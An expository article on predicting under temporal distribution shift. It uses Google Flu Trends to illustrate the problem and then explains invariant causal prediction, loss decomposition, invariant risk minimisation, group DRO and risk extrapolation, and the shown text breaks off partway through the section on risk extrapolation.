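# Causal invariance and latent environments for prediction under temporal distribution shift

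## Why predictors lose accuracy on later data

A predictive model learns patterns from past records and is then applied to later cases. If conditions change in between, those patterns may no longer hold, and accuracy falls. *Temporal drift* is the usual name for a change over time, gradual or sudden, in the joint distribution of a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts (the target). It can affect hospital risk scores, news classifiers and economic forecasts. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on the earlier years of five datasets and measured an average performance drop of 20% on the later years.

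Causal invariance is one response to this loss of accuracy. It assumes that some relations in the data come from the process that produces the target, while others reflect the circumstances of the time. A model built only on the first kind should stay more accurate on later data. To tell the two kinds apart, a method compares *environments*, the conditions under which data arise, such as a season, a policy or a period. Each environment has its own joint distribution of inputs and target. Often the environment of a data point is unrecorded, or *latent*, and the method has to infer it.

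### A flu model meets a new virus

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, is an example of a predictor that lost accuracy on later data. Google wanted to estimate, within about a day, the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report this share weekly, but one to two weeks late, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). Google's engineers counted the 50 million most common US search queries week by week and picked about 40 whose counts followed the CDC's figures closely. They then fitted a linear model on the log-odds scale to predict the share of visits from the share of those queries, according to *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). The model worked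 very well at first. In the 2007–08 season, which was used for validation, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's data across nine regions, as *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* reports.

In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, A(H1N1), reached the United States. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, found that the correlation between Google's flu estimates and the CDC's data was 0.906 up to the end of March 2009 but 0.290 in the first wave of the pandemic, even after they left out two weeks of extreme media attention. Olson and colleagues, who worked at neither organization, found a much closer weekly fit in the early wave (an R² of 0.91), so the correlation probably depends a good deal on which weeks are included. But they also found that Google's estimates were far too low. Summed over that wave, visits above the seasonal baseline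 came to 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's estimates. This error is safer evidence of lost accuracy than the correlation, which can be high even when the estimates miss nearly all of the excess visits.

The queries the model used partly explain its error. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and about their symptoms made up 48% of its query volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the earlier relation between searches and illness implied. When Cook and colleagues built models on single queries, the one using "symptoms of flu" still tracked illness closely, while those using "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" gave estimates that were much too low. They are cautious about the cause because the virus also arrived in spring rather than winter, and people with mild illness may have gone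 to the doctor more readily.

Google refitted the model in September 2009 using data that included the first months of the pandemic. The new version had a correlation of 0.945 over the first wave, which is unsurprising because its training data included those weeks. Olson and colleagues found that it erred in the other direction in the 2012/13 season, estimating a peak of 10.6% of visits when the actual peak was 6.1%. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to the article *Social media*.

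### Two kinds of change, and what is special about time

Write $X$ for the inputs (here, search counts), $Y$ for the target (the share of visits) and $P_t(X,Y)$ for their joint distribution at time $t$. It splits into two factors:

$$P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$$

- **Covariate shift** is a change in $P_t(X)$ while $P_t(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. People search more because more of them are ill, but a given amount of searching still goes with the same amount of illness.
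- **Concept shift** is a change in $P_t(Y \mid X)$. The same amount of searching now goes with more illness, or less.

The flu model faced concept shift in 2009, though other things may have changed too. Covariate shift can also reduce accuracy, because a model may fit badly in a range of inputs for which it had few examples, but more data or a more flexible model can help. Under concept shift, even a model that fits the past perfectly has learned a relation that no longer holds. In *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work on time-series drift for addressing only changes in the input distribution.

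Shift over time differs in some ways from shift between hospitals or countries, although much of the theory treats them alike. Time is ordered, so past changes may show a trend. The change is often gradual. In the preprint titles that Yao and colleagues collected, "neural network attack" was at first a phrase from computer security and drifted over the years into machine learning. Future data also can't be sampled in advance. A hospital can test a model from elsewhere on its own patients before adopting it, but not on next year's patients. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) describes this problem using a small set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ that the data cover, such as blocks of consecutive months in an economic series, and a much larger set $\mathcal{F}$ that also includes all future scenarios.

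Timestamps help because almost every record has one, but a timestamp is not an environment label. Two successive months may have the same distribution, and a new policy may change it overnight. Dividing the data into time blocks therefore means guessing when the distribution changes. *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) argues against any short list of environments because drift is continuous, as when researchers in a citation network gradually move between fields.

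### Season, input, target

Nearly all predictive models learn by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing the function $f$ with the smallest average loss on the pooled training data:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

If later data come from the same distribution as the training data, suitable empirical risk minimization (ERM) algorithms are guaranteed in theory to approach the lowest achievable error as the training data grow. But ERM uses any correlation that lowers the average training error, whether or not that correlation will last. In flu forecasting, for example, Liu and colleagues count temperature as a stable input and hospital records as an unstable one, because the proportion of flu cases among all records varies with the season.

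To say where an unstable correlation comes from takes a model of how the data arise. A *structural causal model* is a graph of variables with an equation for each. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, every variable gets its value by an assignment $X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ are its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and $U_i$ is independent noise. For a season $E$, an input $X$ and a target $Y$ the model could be:

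$$E := U_E, \qquad X := f_X(E, U_X), \qquad Y := f_Y(X, E, U_Y)$$

The season influences both the input $X$ and the target $Y$, which makes it a *confounder*. It creates an association between them whether or not $X$ affects $Y$.

In an invented example, half of all weeks are winter weeks and the rest are summer weeks. Searches for cough remedies are high in 80% of winter weeks and 20% of summer weeks. Illness is high in 60% of winter weeks and 10% of summer weeks. Searching does not cause illness, and within each season the two are independent. ERM with squared error, trained on searches alone, learns to predict a 50% chance of high illness when searches are high and 20% when they are low. These conditional probabilities are correct, and searches help predict illness because they indicate the season.

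Now suppose someone increases searches, for example with an advertising campaign. The *do-operator* describes such an intervention. $do(X=x)$ replaces the equation for $X$ with $X := x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. The chance of high illness under $do(X=\text{high})$ is 35%, the plain average over the two seasons. In general, *back-door adjustment* gives this probability as a weighted average over the confounder. Observing high searches is therefore different from causing them. Schölkopf and colleagues give a similar example in which the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although adding storks would not increase the number of babies.

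With the same numbers, concept shift can arise without any change in how illness comes about. If the model runs only in summer, high illness follows high searches 10% of the time instead of 50%. The equations for searches and illness stay the same, and only the mix of seasons changes. An analyst whose data omits the season sees $P(Y \mid X)$ change. If the season $E$ is recorded as an input, $P(Y \mid X, E)$ stays the same, and the apparent concept shift is covariate shift. Much of the interest in latent environments comes from this effect of leaving out a variable.

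### The conjecture that mechanisms are stable

The methods assume that, given all its direct causes, the target keeps the same conditional distribution under interventions on any variables except the target itself (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015, *Causal inference using invariant prediction*). This may no longer hold if one of the direct causes is left out or replaced with an indirect cause. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first formal version of the idea, in the 1940s, and economists have since discussed it as "autonomy".

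Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature also differ. But the distribution of temperature *given* altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics applies. This relation, from cause to effect, transfers between the countries, while the distribution of altitude given temperature does not. Schölkopf and colleagues draw from this a general principle, *independent causal mechanisms*: the processes that produce the variables are separate modules, and changing one does not change the others. They also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few of these modules.

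A *spurious feature* is an input whose association with the target can change between environments. An *invariant predictor* is built on features whose relation to the target is the same in every environment considered. If the conjecture holds, an invariant predictor that uses the target's direct causes should stay accurate on later data.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary because learning under arbitrary change is impossible, as *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) points out. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) assumes that every difference between environments is an intervention on some mechanism, and that the target's own mechanism never changes. An analyst can check invariance in the environments already seen, but expecting it to hold in later ones is an extrapolation.

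There are several ways for it to fail. The mechanism of the target may itself change, as it would in the flu case if ill people became quicker to see a doctor. More often, perhaps, a direct cause is missing from the data. Liu and colleagues write $Z$ for such a cause (a novel epidemic, a sudden change of policy) and $X_I$ for the inputs that directly cause the target. Then in environment $e$

$$P^e(Y \mid X_I) = \sum_Z P(Y \mid X_I, Z)\,P^e(Z \mid X_I)$$

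and if $Z$ is more common in some environments than in others, the left-hand side varies even though the true mechanism $P(Y \mid X_I, Z)$ is constant. Flu outbreaks, which are more frequent in winter, are their example.

The flu searches were effects of illness, or of worry about it, and not causes, yet the query "symptoms of flu" remained predictive. A stable relation need not be a direct causal one, and the conjecture is only that direct causes are a good place to look. The conjecture is still widely used. *CGRL* (2026), for example, starts from it to predict labels for the nodes of a graph. However, *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks on real tabular data in which ordinary models do as well as invariance methods or better.

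### Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and causal effects

Papers in this area often speak of *out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation*, meaning accuracy on data from a distribution not seen in training, without retraining on it. The term covers two aims, the best average accuracy over later periods and the best accuracy in the worst later period. It is often also used for a third aim that is not about prediction, finding the correct causal effect of an input on the target. Yao and colleagues report average and worst-period accuracy separately, which is good practice because the same model may not be best on both.

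An extension of the search example shows this. The table gives the expected squared error (lower is better) for three forecasts of high illness: the ERM forecast from searches (50% or 20%), a flat 35% that ignores searches, and a forecast from the season itself (60% or 10%).

| Later period | From searches | Flat 35% | From the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.2050 | 0.2275 | 0.1650 |
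| Summer only | 0.1300 | 0.1525 | 0.0900 |
| Search habits reversed between seasons | 0.2950 | 0.2275 | 0.1650 |

The season forecast uses the only direct cause of illness in the example and has the lowest error in every period, so it is the best choice if the season is recorded. If the season is latent, the choice is between the flat forecast and the search-based one. The flat forecast correctly gives searches no causal effect, and its worst-case error is lower. But using searches, the spurious feature, lowers the error by 0.0225 in each period with the old search habits and raises it by 0.0675 in each period with reversed habits. It therefore raises the average error only if habits are reversed in more than a quarter of later periods. How often that happens depends on the application and cannot be derived mathematically.

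Worst-case accuracy and causal effects do coincide under strong conditions. For linear models Bühlmann considers the coefficients $b$ that solve

$$\min_b \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\big]$$

and shows that they equal the causal coefficients if $\mathcal{F}$ contains every environment that leaves the target's own equation alone, however violently it shifts the inputs. Real shifts are seldom so violent, and against milder ones the causal coefficients can be needlessly cautious. The two aims also separate when the environment acts directly on the target or on hidden variables. In that setting the data cannot reveal the causal effect in general, but *anchor regression*, a method that Bühlmann describes, still finds the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error over shifts of a chosen strength, provided they resemble the shifts in the training data.

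A model that is more accurate than another on data like its training data can become less accurate than the other when the distribution changes. In an experiment in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a non-causal model had a lower error than a causally constrained one on data like the training data, but a higher error once the correlations among the inputs changed.

It helps to settle on an aim before choosing a method. The analyst can then find out what has changed and whether any relation has stayed the same. If the periods are known, the analyst can train a predictor to be stable across them; if the environments are unlabelled, the analyst has to infer them first. Another option is to separate the environment from the signal and adjust for it or, where the data form a network that changes over time, to replace the unstable parts of the graph. When the relation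 to the target is itself changing, the analyst should model the change or update the model instead of seeking stability. In every case, the predictor should be tested on data later than any used in training.

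## Finding out what has changed and whether any relation is stable

When a model has lost accuracy, it helps to know how much of the loss comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift, because the two need different repairs. If only the inputs have changed, reweighting the old data may be enough. Under concept shift, the analyst needs new labels, new inputs, or a part of the old relation that still holds, and can use statistical tests to look for such a part.

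### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the rise in a model's average loss into three terms. The method needs labelled cases from both periods, but far fewer from the later period than training a new model would need.

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the later one. Write $R_P(x)$ for the model's average loss on training-period cases with input $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ for the same average in the later period. The difference $R_Q(x) - R_P(x)$ measures concept shift at $x$, but it exists only for inputs that occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$ over the inputs, with most of its weight on inputs that are common in both:

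$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The rise in loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

The first term is large if inputs that were already difficult in training are more common in the later period. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Cai and colleagues warn that the distinction between these two terms is partly arbitrary, and that it is often best to treat them as one kind of problem.

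Nobody can sample from $S$ directly, so the method reweights the data:

1. Average the model's loss on held-out cases from the training period, and on the later cases.
2. Train a second classifier to tell, from the inputs alone, which period a case comes from. Let $\pi(x)$ be its probability for the later period and $\alpha$ the share of later cases in the pooled data.
3. Give each training-period case the weight $\pi(x)/[(1-\alpha)\pi(x)+\alpha(1-\pi(x))]$. For later cases, put $1-\pi(x)$ in the numerator.
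4. Average the losses again with these weights. This estimates $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$, and subtraction gives the three terms.

The invented example of searches and illness shows what an analyst can and can't learn from the terms. Suppose the model that forecasts illness from searches was trained on equal numbers of winter and summer weeks but is now used only in winter. Its expected squared error rises from 0.205 to 0.280. Cai and colleagues allow any feature to replace the inputs in the decomposition, so the table splits this rise twice, once by searches and once by season.

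| Feature used | Harder familiar cases | Concept shift | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | +0.0165 | +0.0761 | −0.0176 |
| Season | +0.0750 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier summer-only case, the apparent concept shift disappears once the season is recorded, because the model was always less accurate in winter weeks and there are now more of them. Refitting on the winter weeks alone would reduce the error to 0.240 without new data. A large concept-shift term is therefore a reason to look for a missing variable before concluding that the target's mechanism has changed.

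Cai and colleagues constructed a case of this kind from 2018 US census data. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and left education out of the inputs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education, and the decomposition attributed a substantial part of the loss to concept shift. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

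They also created two shifts in the inputs. A model trained only on people aged up to 25 was 66% accurate on the general population, and they attributed most of the drop in accuracy to new inputs. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data over-represented young people but included other ages, the term for harder familiar inputs was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

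The last case from Cai and colleagues, a shift over both time and place, shows that making the feature distributions alike can turn covariate shift into concept shift. The task is to classify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and later images from 2016 onwards. They compared ERM with DANN, a method that learns features whose distribution looks the same in training and later data, and split each model's loss using the features it had learned. For ERM, most of the loss came from changes in the distribution of the features. DANN reduced that part, as intended, but the relation between its features and the target changed much more, and it was no more accurate than ERM on the later images.

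Concept shift stands out in two of these five decompositions, the employment model and DANN. This doesn't show how common it is, because the five decompositions cover only four shifts (both satellite models faced the same one), and Cai and colleagues arranged the other three themselves. Namkoong is also a co-author of the WhyShift study, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues, 2023), which *When Shift Happens* cites and which uses tabular datasets as illustrations. For any particular application, it is safer to run the decomposition than to assume that concept shift will or won't stand out.

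### Testing every subset of inputs

The decomposition can show that a relation has changed without showing which inputs are responsible. *Invariant causal prediction*, the method that Peters and colleagues built on the stability of direct causes, searches for the inputs whose relation to the target has held. In its linear form it assumes that some set $S^*$ of inputs satisfies, in every environment $e$,

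$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

where the coefficients $\gamma^*$ are nonzero only for inputs in $S^*$, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution in every environment. The inputs themselves may change in any way. The direct causes of the target form such a set if no environment acts on the target itself and no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

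The faster of the two versions that Peters and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Take every subset $S$ of the inputs, including the empty one, and regress the target on $S$ using the data from all environments together.
2. For each environment, test whether the residuals there have the same mean and the same variance as the residuals elsewhere. Reject $S$ if the p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is below a level $\alpha$ such as 5%.
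3. Return the intersection of all the subsets that survive, that is, the inputs that belong to every one of them.

The slower version fits the regression on all environments but one, predicts the target in the one left out, and checks the errors with a Chow test, a standard test of whether two samples follow the same regression.

Yeast data in the same paper illustrate the test. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in strains where biologists had deleted some other gene than in ordinary yeast, so the test rejects the empty subset. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the test does not reject the subset containing that gene.

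The method comes with a guarantee. If $\hat S$ is the set it returns, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because the test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and an intersection that includes $S^*$ can't contain anything outside it. Testing many subsets doesn't weaken the guarantee. Once $S^*$ is accepted, mistakes on other subsets can only change which members of $S^*$ the method returns. Peters and colleagues checked this in 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. Their method returned a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, while error rates for the other methods reached 40% or more. This control of false causes reduced the method's power. It was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise.

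### Why the answer is often empty

The guarantee holds even if the method always returns nothing, and in practice it often returns nothing. The search example shows two reasons why this happens. The table assumes unlimited data and a test that compares two environments on the chance of high illness given the inputs in the subset.

| Environments compared | Is the season recorded? | Subsets that survive | Result |
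|---|---|---|---|
| Both seasons; winter only | Yes | {season}, {season, searches} | {season} |
| Both seasons; winter only | No | None | Empty |
| Old search habits; reversed habits | Yes | Empty subset, {season}, {season, searches} | Empty |

In the second row, a direct cause is missing, so no subset gives a stable relation. In the third row, the cause is included, but both environments have the same mix of seasons. Illness is therefore equally common in both, so the empty subset passes the invariance test, and the intersection of all subsets that pass is empty. Because the environments differ only in search habits, comparing them reveals that searches are unreliable but not that the season matters.

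An empty result can also come from two inputs that carry nearly the same information. If each alone gives a stable relation, both single-input subsets survive but share no input. Small samples also make every difference hard to detect, so too many subsets survive.

More varied environments make it easier to identify the direct causes. In the linear Gaussian case, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can in principle recover all of them if, for example, each input is separately intervened on in some environment and set to a value other than its usual mean. For some graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Historical data seldom include such a range of interventions.

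Computation also limits the search, since $p$ inputs have $2^p$ subsets. The search can stop as soon as the empty subset is accepted. To shorten the search further, the analyst can first select a few promising inputs with a regression method such as the lasso. If that selection includes all the direct causes with probability $1-\alpha$, the guarantee falls to $1-2\alpha$.

The returned set contains only inputs that can be identified as causes from the data, and it may omit others that a stable relation needs. If {A, B} and {A, C} pass the test, the method returns their intersection, {A}, even though the test may well have rejected {A} on its own. A predictor should therefore use one of the subsets that passed rather than their intersection.

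### Ordered data without labelled environments

With data over time, the simplest environments are consecutive blocks, such as years. Poorly placed blocks don't invalidate the guarantee, because a relation that holds in two regimes also holds in a block that mixes them. They do reduce statistical power, because mixing makes the environments more alike. The guarantee does require that the analyst not split the data by the target or by anything the target affects.

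Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, do away with fixed environments. They assume that one linear relation, with the same coefficients and the same Gaussian noise, holds at every time point:

$$Y_t = \mu + X_t^{S^*}\beta + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise must be independent over time and independent of the inputs in $S^*$. The inputs may change suddenly, gradually or at every step, and the analyst doesn't need to know when. But a policy that alters the target's equation halfway through the record violates the assumption about the target, as does a lasting change in the size of the noise.

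To test a subset, they regress the target on it over the whole record and divide the residuals by their overall length. If the relation is constant, the distribution of these scaled residuals depends only on the inputs, and a computer can simulate it by putting random Gaussian noise through the same steps. The analyst then chooses a statistic that measures change over time, and rejects the subset if the observed value is extreme compared with the simulated ones. Any statistic keeps the error rate at the chosen level. The choice affects only which changes the test can detect:

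- For sudden changes, place a grid of possible change points on the record and compare the regression coefficients and residual variances between the resulting blocks. The simulation accounts for the many overlapping comparisons.
- For gradual changes, fit a smooth curve to the residuals over time and measure how far it departs from zero. A curve fitted to the squared residuals shows changes in variance.
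- For more complicated changes, use a general measure of dependence between the residuals and time.

A plot of residuals against time may not show that a relation has reversed. In an example from the same paper, the slope is 1 for the first 100 observations and −1 for the next 100. A single regression on all 200 observations gives a slope near zero, and the residuals have the same mean and variance in both halves. Regressing the residuals on the input separately in each half gives slopes of 1 and −1. The faster version of the original method would also fail to detect this reversal, because it compares only means and variances.

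Pfister and colleagues advise against estimating the change points first and then applying the original method, because this can void the guarantee or reduce statistical power. In their simulations, their own method performed only slightly worse when the change points were unknown.

**Lags.** The target often also depends on its own past and on earlier values of the inputs. The method then adds the last $p$ values of every variable to each regression and tests which inputs affect the target within the same time step. It assumes that the lagged effects are also linear and constant. With too few lags, some dependence over time remains in the residuals and the test may reject every subset. Too many lags use up data and reduce power.

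A hidden variable doesn't weaken the guarantee if it isn't a direct cause of the target. If hidden variables influence both the target and the inputs, the guarantee is weaker. Under further assumptions, the inputs the method returns are direct or indirect causes of the target, but it will find fewer of them.

Pfister and colleagues applied the method to the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc, using monthly data from January 1999 to January 2017 and nine possible causes. Once they included lags, the mean and the coefficients were fairly stable, so tests for changes in them could not reject the empty subset. But the residual variance was not stable, and with four lags, three of the tests that respond to variance identified the share of foreign currency investments in the Swiss National Bank's assets and Swiss GDP, both at the 5% level. Two other tests lacked the power to do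 so.

Pfister and colleagues find the result economically plausible and present it only as an illustration. There is reason for caution because they limited the analysis to tests for changes in variance after seeing that the other tests found nothing. Their GDP series is also in euros, converted at the month's average exchange rate, so it partly contains the exchange rate it is supposed to explain.

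Some later methods allow the relations themselves to change. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Dynamic Invariant Causal Prediction in Environmental Time Series*, deal with sensors at many sites that can't share their raw data. They assume that effects within a time step change smoothly over time but are the same at every site, while lagged effects are constant. Each site sends summary statistics to a server, which tests for links between variables in the pooled statistics and removes those that fail. A link that passes but is absent at one or more sites stays in the model with a penalty. A second phase fits the remaining links as smooth functions of time, and the sites exchange only model parameters.

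Unlike the invariance of Pfister and colleagues, this kind holds across places, and the aim is to find a whole causal graph rather than the causes of one target. The abstract's claim of better accuracy is relative to unnamed "baseline methods A and B", so for now the method is best regarded as a proposal. Hao and colleagues also list SpaceTime (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025), which handles changes over time and between environments but needs all the data in one place.

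### Choosing the next step

If most of the loss comes from changes in the inputs, ordinary training on reweighted or newly collected data is the natural first attempt, and the analyst has little reason to give up useful features for stability. If most of it comes from concept shift, the analyst should first ask what unrecorded variable could explain it, as education did in Maryland. Recording that variable may cost less than labelling enough new data to retrain. If it can't be recorded, the environment is latent and the analyst has to infer it.

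If a subset of inputs passes the tests and has some predictive value, the analyst can train on it and check it on later data. When there are too many inputs to search, or they are images or text with no meaningful individual features, gradient-based training can serve a similar aim without testing subsets one by one.

The method returns an empty result both when it rejects no subsets and when it rejects all of them, so the list of surviving subsets is needed to distinguish the two cases. If the empty subset is on the list, the test found no detectable change in the target's distribution. The relation may still be unstable, because the test can miss a change if the periods are too alike, the sample is too small or the statistic is insensitive to that kind of change. Longer or more varied records would help, but a different model probably wouldn't.

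If every subset fails, no relation of the assumed form has held over the whole record with the inputs available. The target's mechanism may have changed, but a curved relation, a missing lag or an unrecorded cause can produce the same result. In a very large dataset, even a trivial departure from the model can be statistically significant. It therefore makes sense to try a more flexible regression and further inputs first. If the failures persist, the relation may be only partly stable, and the analyst may have to model the change or update the predictor. Peters and colleagues suggest a test for cases where something acted on the target in only a few environments. It accepts a subset if the relation holds in all but a small number of environments, and the analyst needn't identify the exceptions in advance.

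## Training a predictor to be stable across known periods

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), risk extrapolation and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) are alternatives to testing subsets of inputs one by one. Each changes the quantity that ordinary training minimises, so gradient descent can be used to train a neural network for stability. The analyst has to specify which environment each training case comes from. In data collected over time, the environments might be the years before and after a reform, or successive windows of the record.

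### A stable input and an unstable one

An example adapted from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, has one input that causes the target and one that the target causes:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The target $Y$ could be the level of a river, $X_1$ the rainfall upstream and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge, each measured as a deviation from its average. The variance $s$ is larger in stormy periods, while the gauge's error always has variance 1. Suppose the training data come from a calm period with $s=1$ and a stormy one with $s=4$.

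Least-squares regression on both inputs gives rainfall the coefficient $1/(s+1)$ and the gauge $s/(s+1)$. These coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) in the calm period and (0.2, 0.8) in the stormy one, when the gauge's error matters less. Regression on the gauge alone gives it a coefficient of 0.67 in the calm period and 0.89 in the stormy one. Regression on rainfall alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both periods, so this is the only stable relation with any predictive value.

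Invariant causal prediction would not find it, because the noise in the river level has a different variance in each period, so every subset fails the test. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a weaker condition that would hold even when the noise changes.

### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the inputs into features, and a final layer $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e(f)$ for the *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average loss there. The training problem is

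$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss. The constraint requires the same final layer to be the best one in every environment. If $\Phi$ keeps both rainfall and the gauge, no single final layer can do this, because the best coefficients differ between the periods. If $\Phi$ keeps only rainfall, a coefficient of 1 is best in both periods. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, but it has a higher loss.

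For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average target given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$, must be the same in all environments wherever their features overlap. The problem has two levels because each candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate fit of the final layer in every environment. For a large network this is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in three steps:

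1. Turn the constraint into a penalty. The obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best final layer, works badly. If $\Phi$ shrinks the gauge reading almost to zero, the best coefficient on it becomes enormous, so the penalty jumps just beside the solution. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is smoother and, for a convex loss, is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.
2. Fix $w$. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing a single prediction, by making $\Phi$ smaller and $w$ larger.
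3. Set $w$ to the number 1, so that the output of $\Phi$ is itself the prediction. For linear predictors this loses nothing.

The result is known as IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

The first term measures accuracy. The second measures how quickly the loss in an environment changes when all its predictions are multiplied by a number close to 1. With $\lambda=0$ the objective is ERM, and a larger $\lambda$ gives stability more weight.

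With equal amounts of data from the two periods, ERM gives rainfall a coefficient of 0.29 and the gauge 0.71. Its predictions are too large for the calm period and too small for the stormy one, so the gradients are 0.61 and −0.61, and each penalty is 0.37. The stable predictor, which uses rainfall alone, has gradients of zero but a total loss of 5, compared with 1.43 for ERM. Its objective is lower than ERM's once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.8. The best predictor overall keeps some weight on the gauge at any finite $\lambda$, and that weight approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows.

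Training estimates the gradient from small random batches of data. Squaring the gradient from one batch would also square its noise and overstate the penalty, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate batches.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases. A network trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test. One trained with IRM was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network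 trained only on greyscale images.

This result depends partly on how IRM was tuned. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the IRM settings came from a random search that took accuracy in the test environment into account, which an analyst predicting next year's data can't do. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random and used squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected a run using only the training environments, the predictor they got was worse than one that always outputs zero.

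### Penalties that use only the losses

Group DRO minimises the risk in the worst training environment:

$$\min_f \max_e R^e(f)$$

Minimizing the loss on the worst training period also limits the loss on any later period that is a mixture of the training periods, since the loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst component. Large networks need extra regularization for this method to work. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that a network able to fit all its training data has almost no loss in any group, so the worst group's training loss can barely be reduced. They added a strong penalty on the size of the weights, or stopped training early, and raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

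Risk extrapolation (REx) is meant for changes that go beyond those in the training data. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose two forms. The simpler, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks across environments:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

If a predictor has the same risk in all the training environments, then exaggerating the differences between them should not change its risk either. The other form, minimax REx, makes this explicit. Like group DRO, it takes the worst weighted combination of the risks, but it allows negative weights:

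$$\min_f \max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \; \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$$

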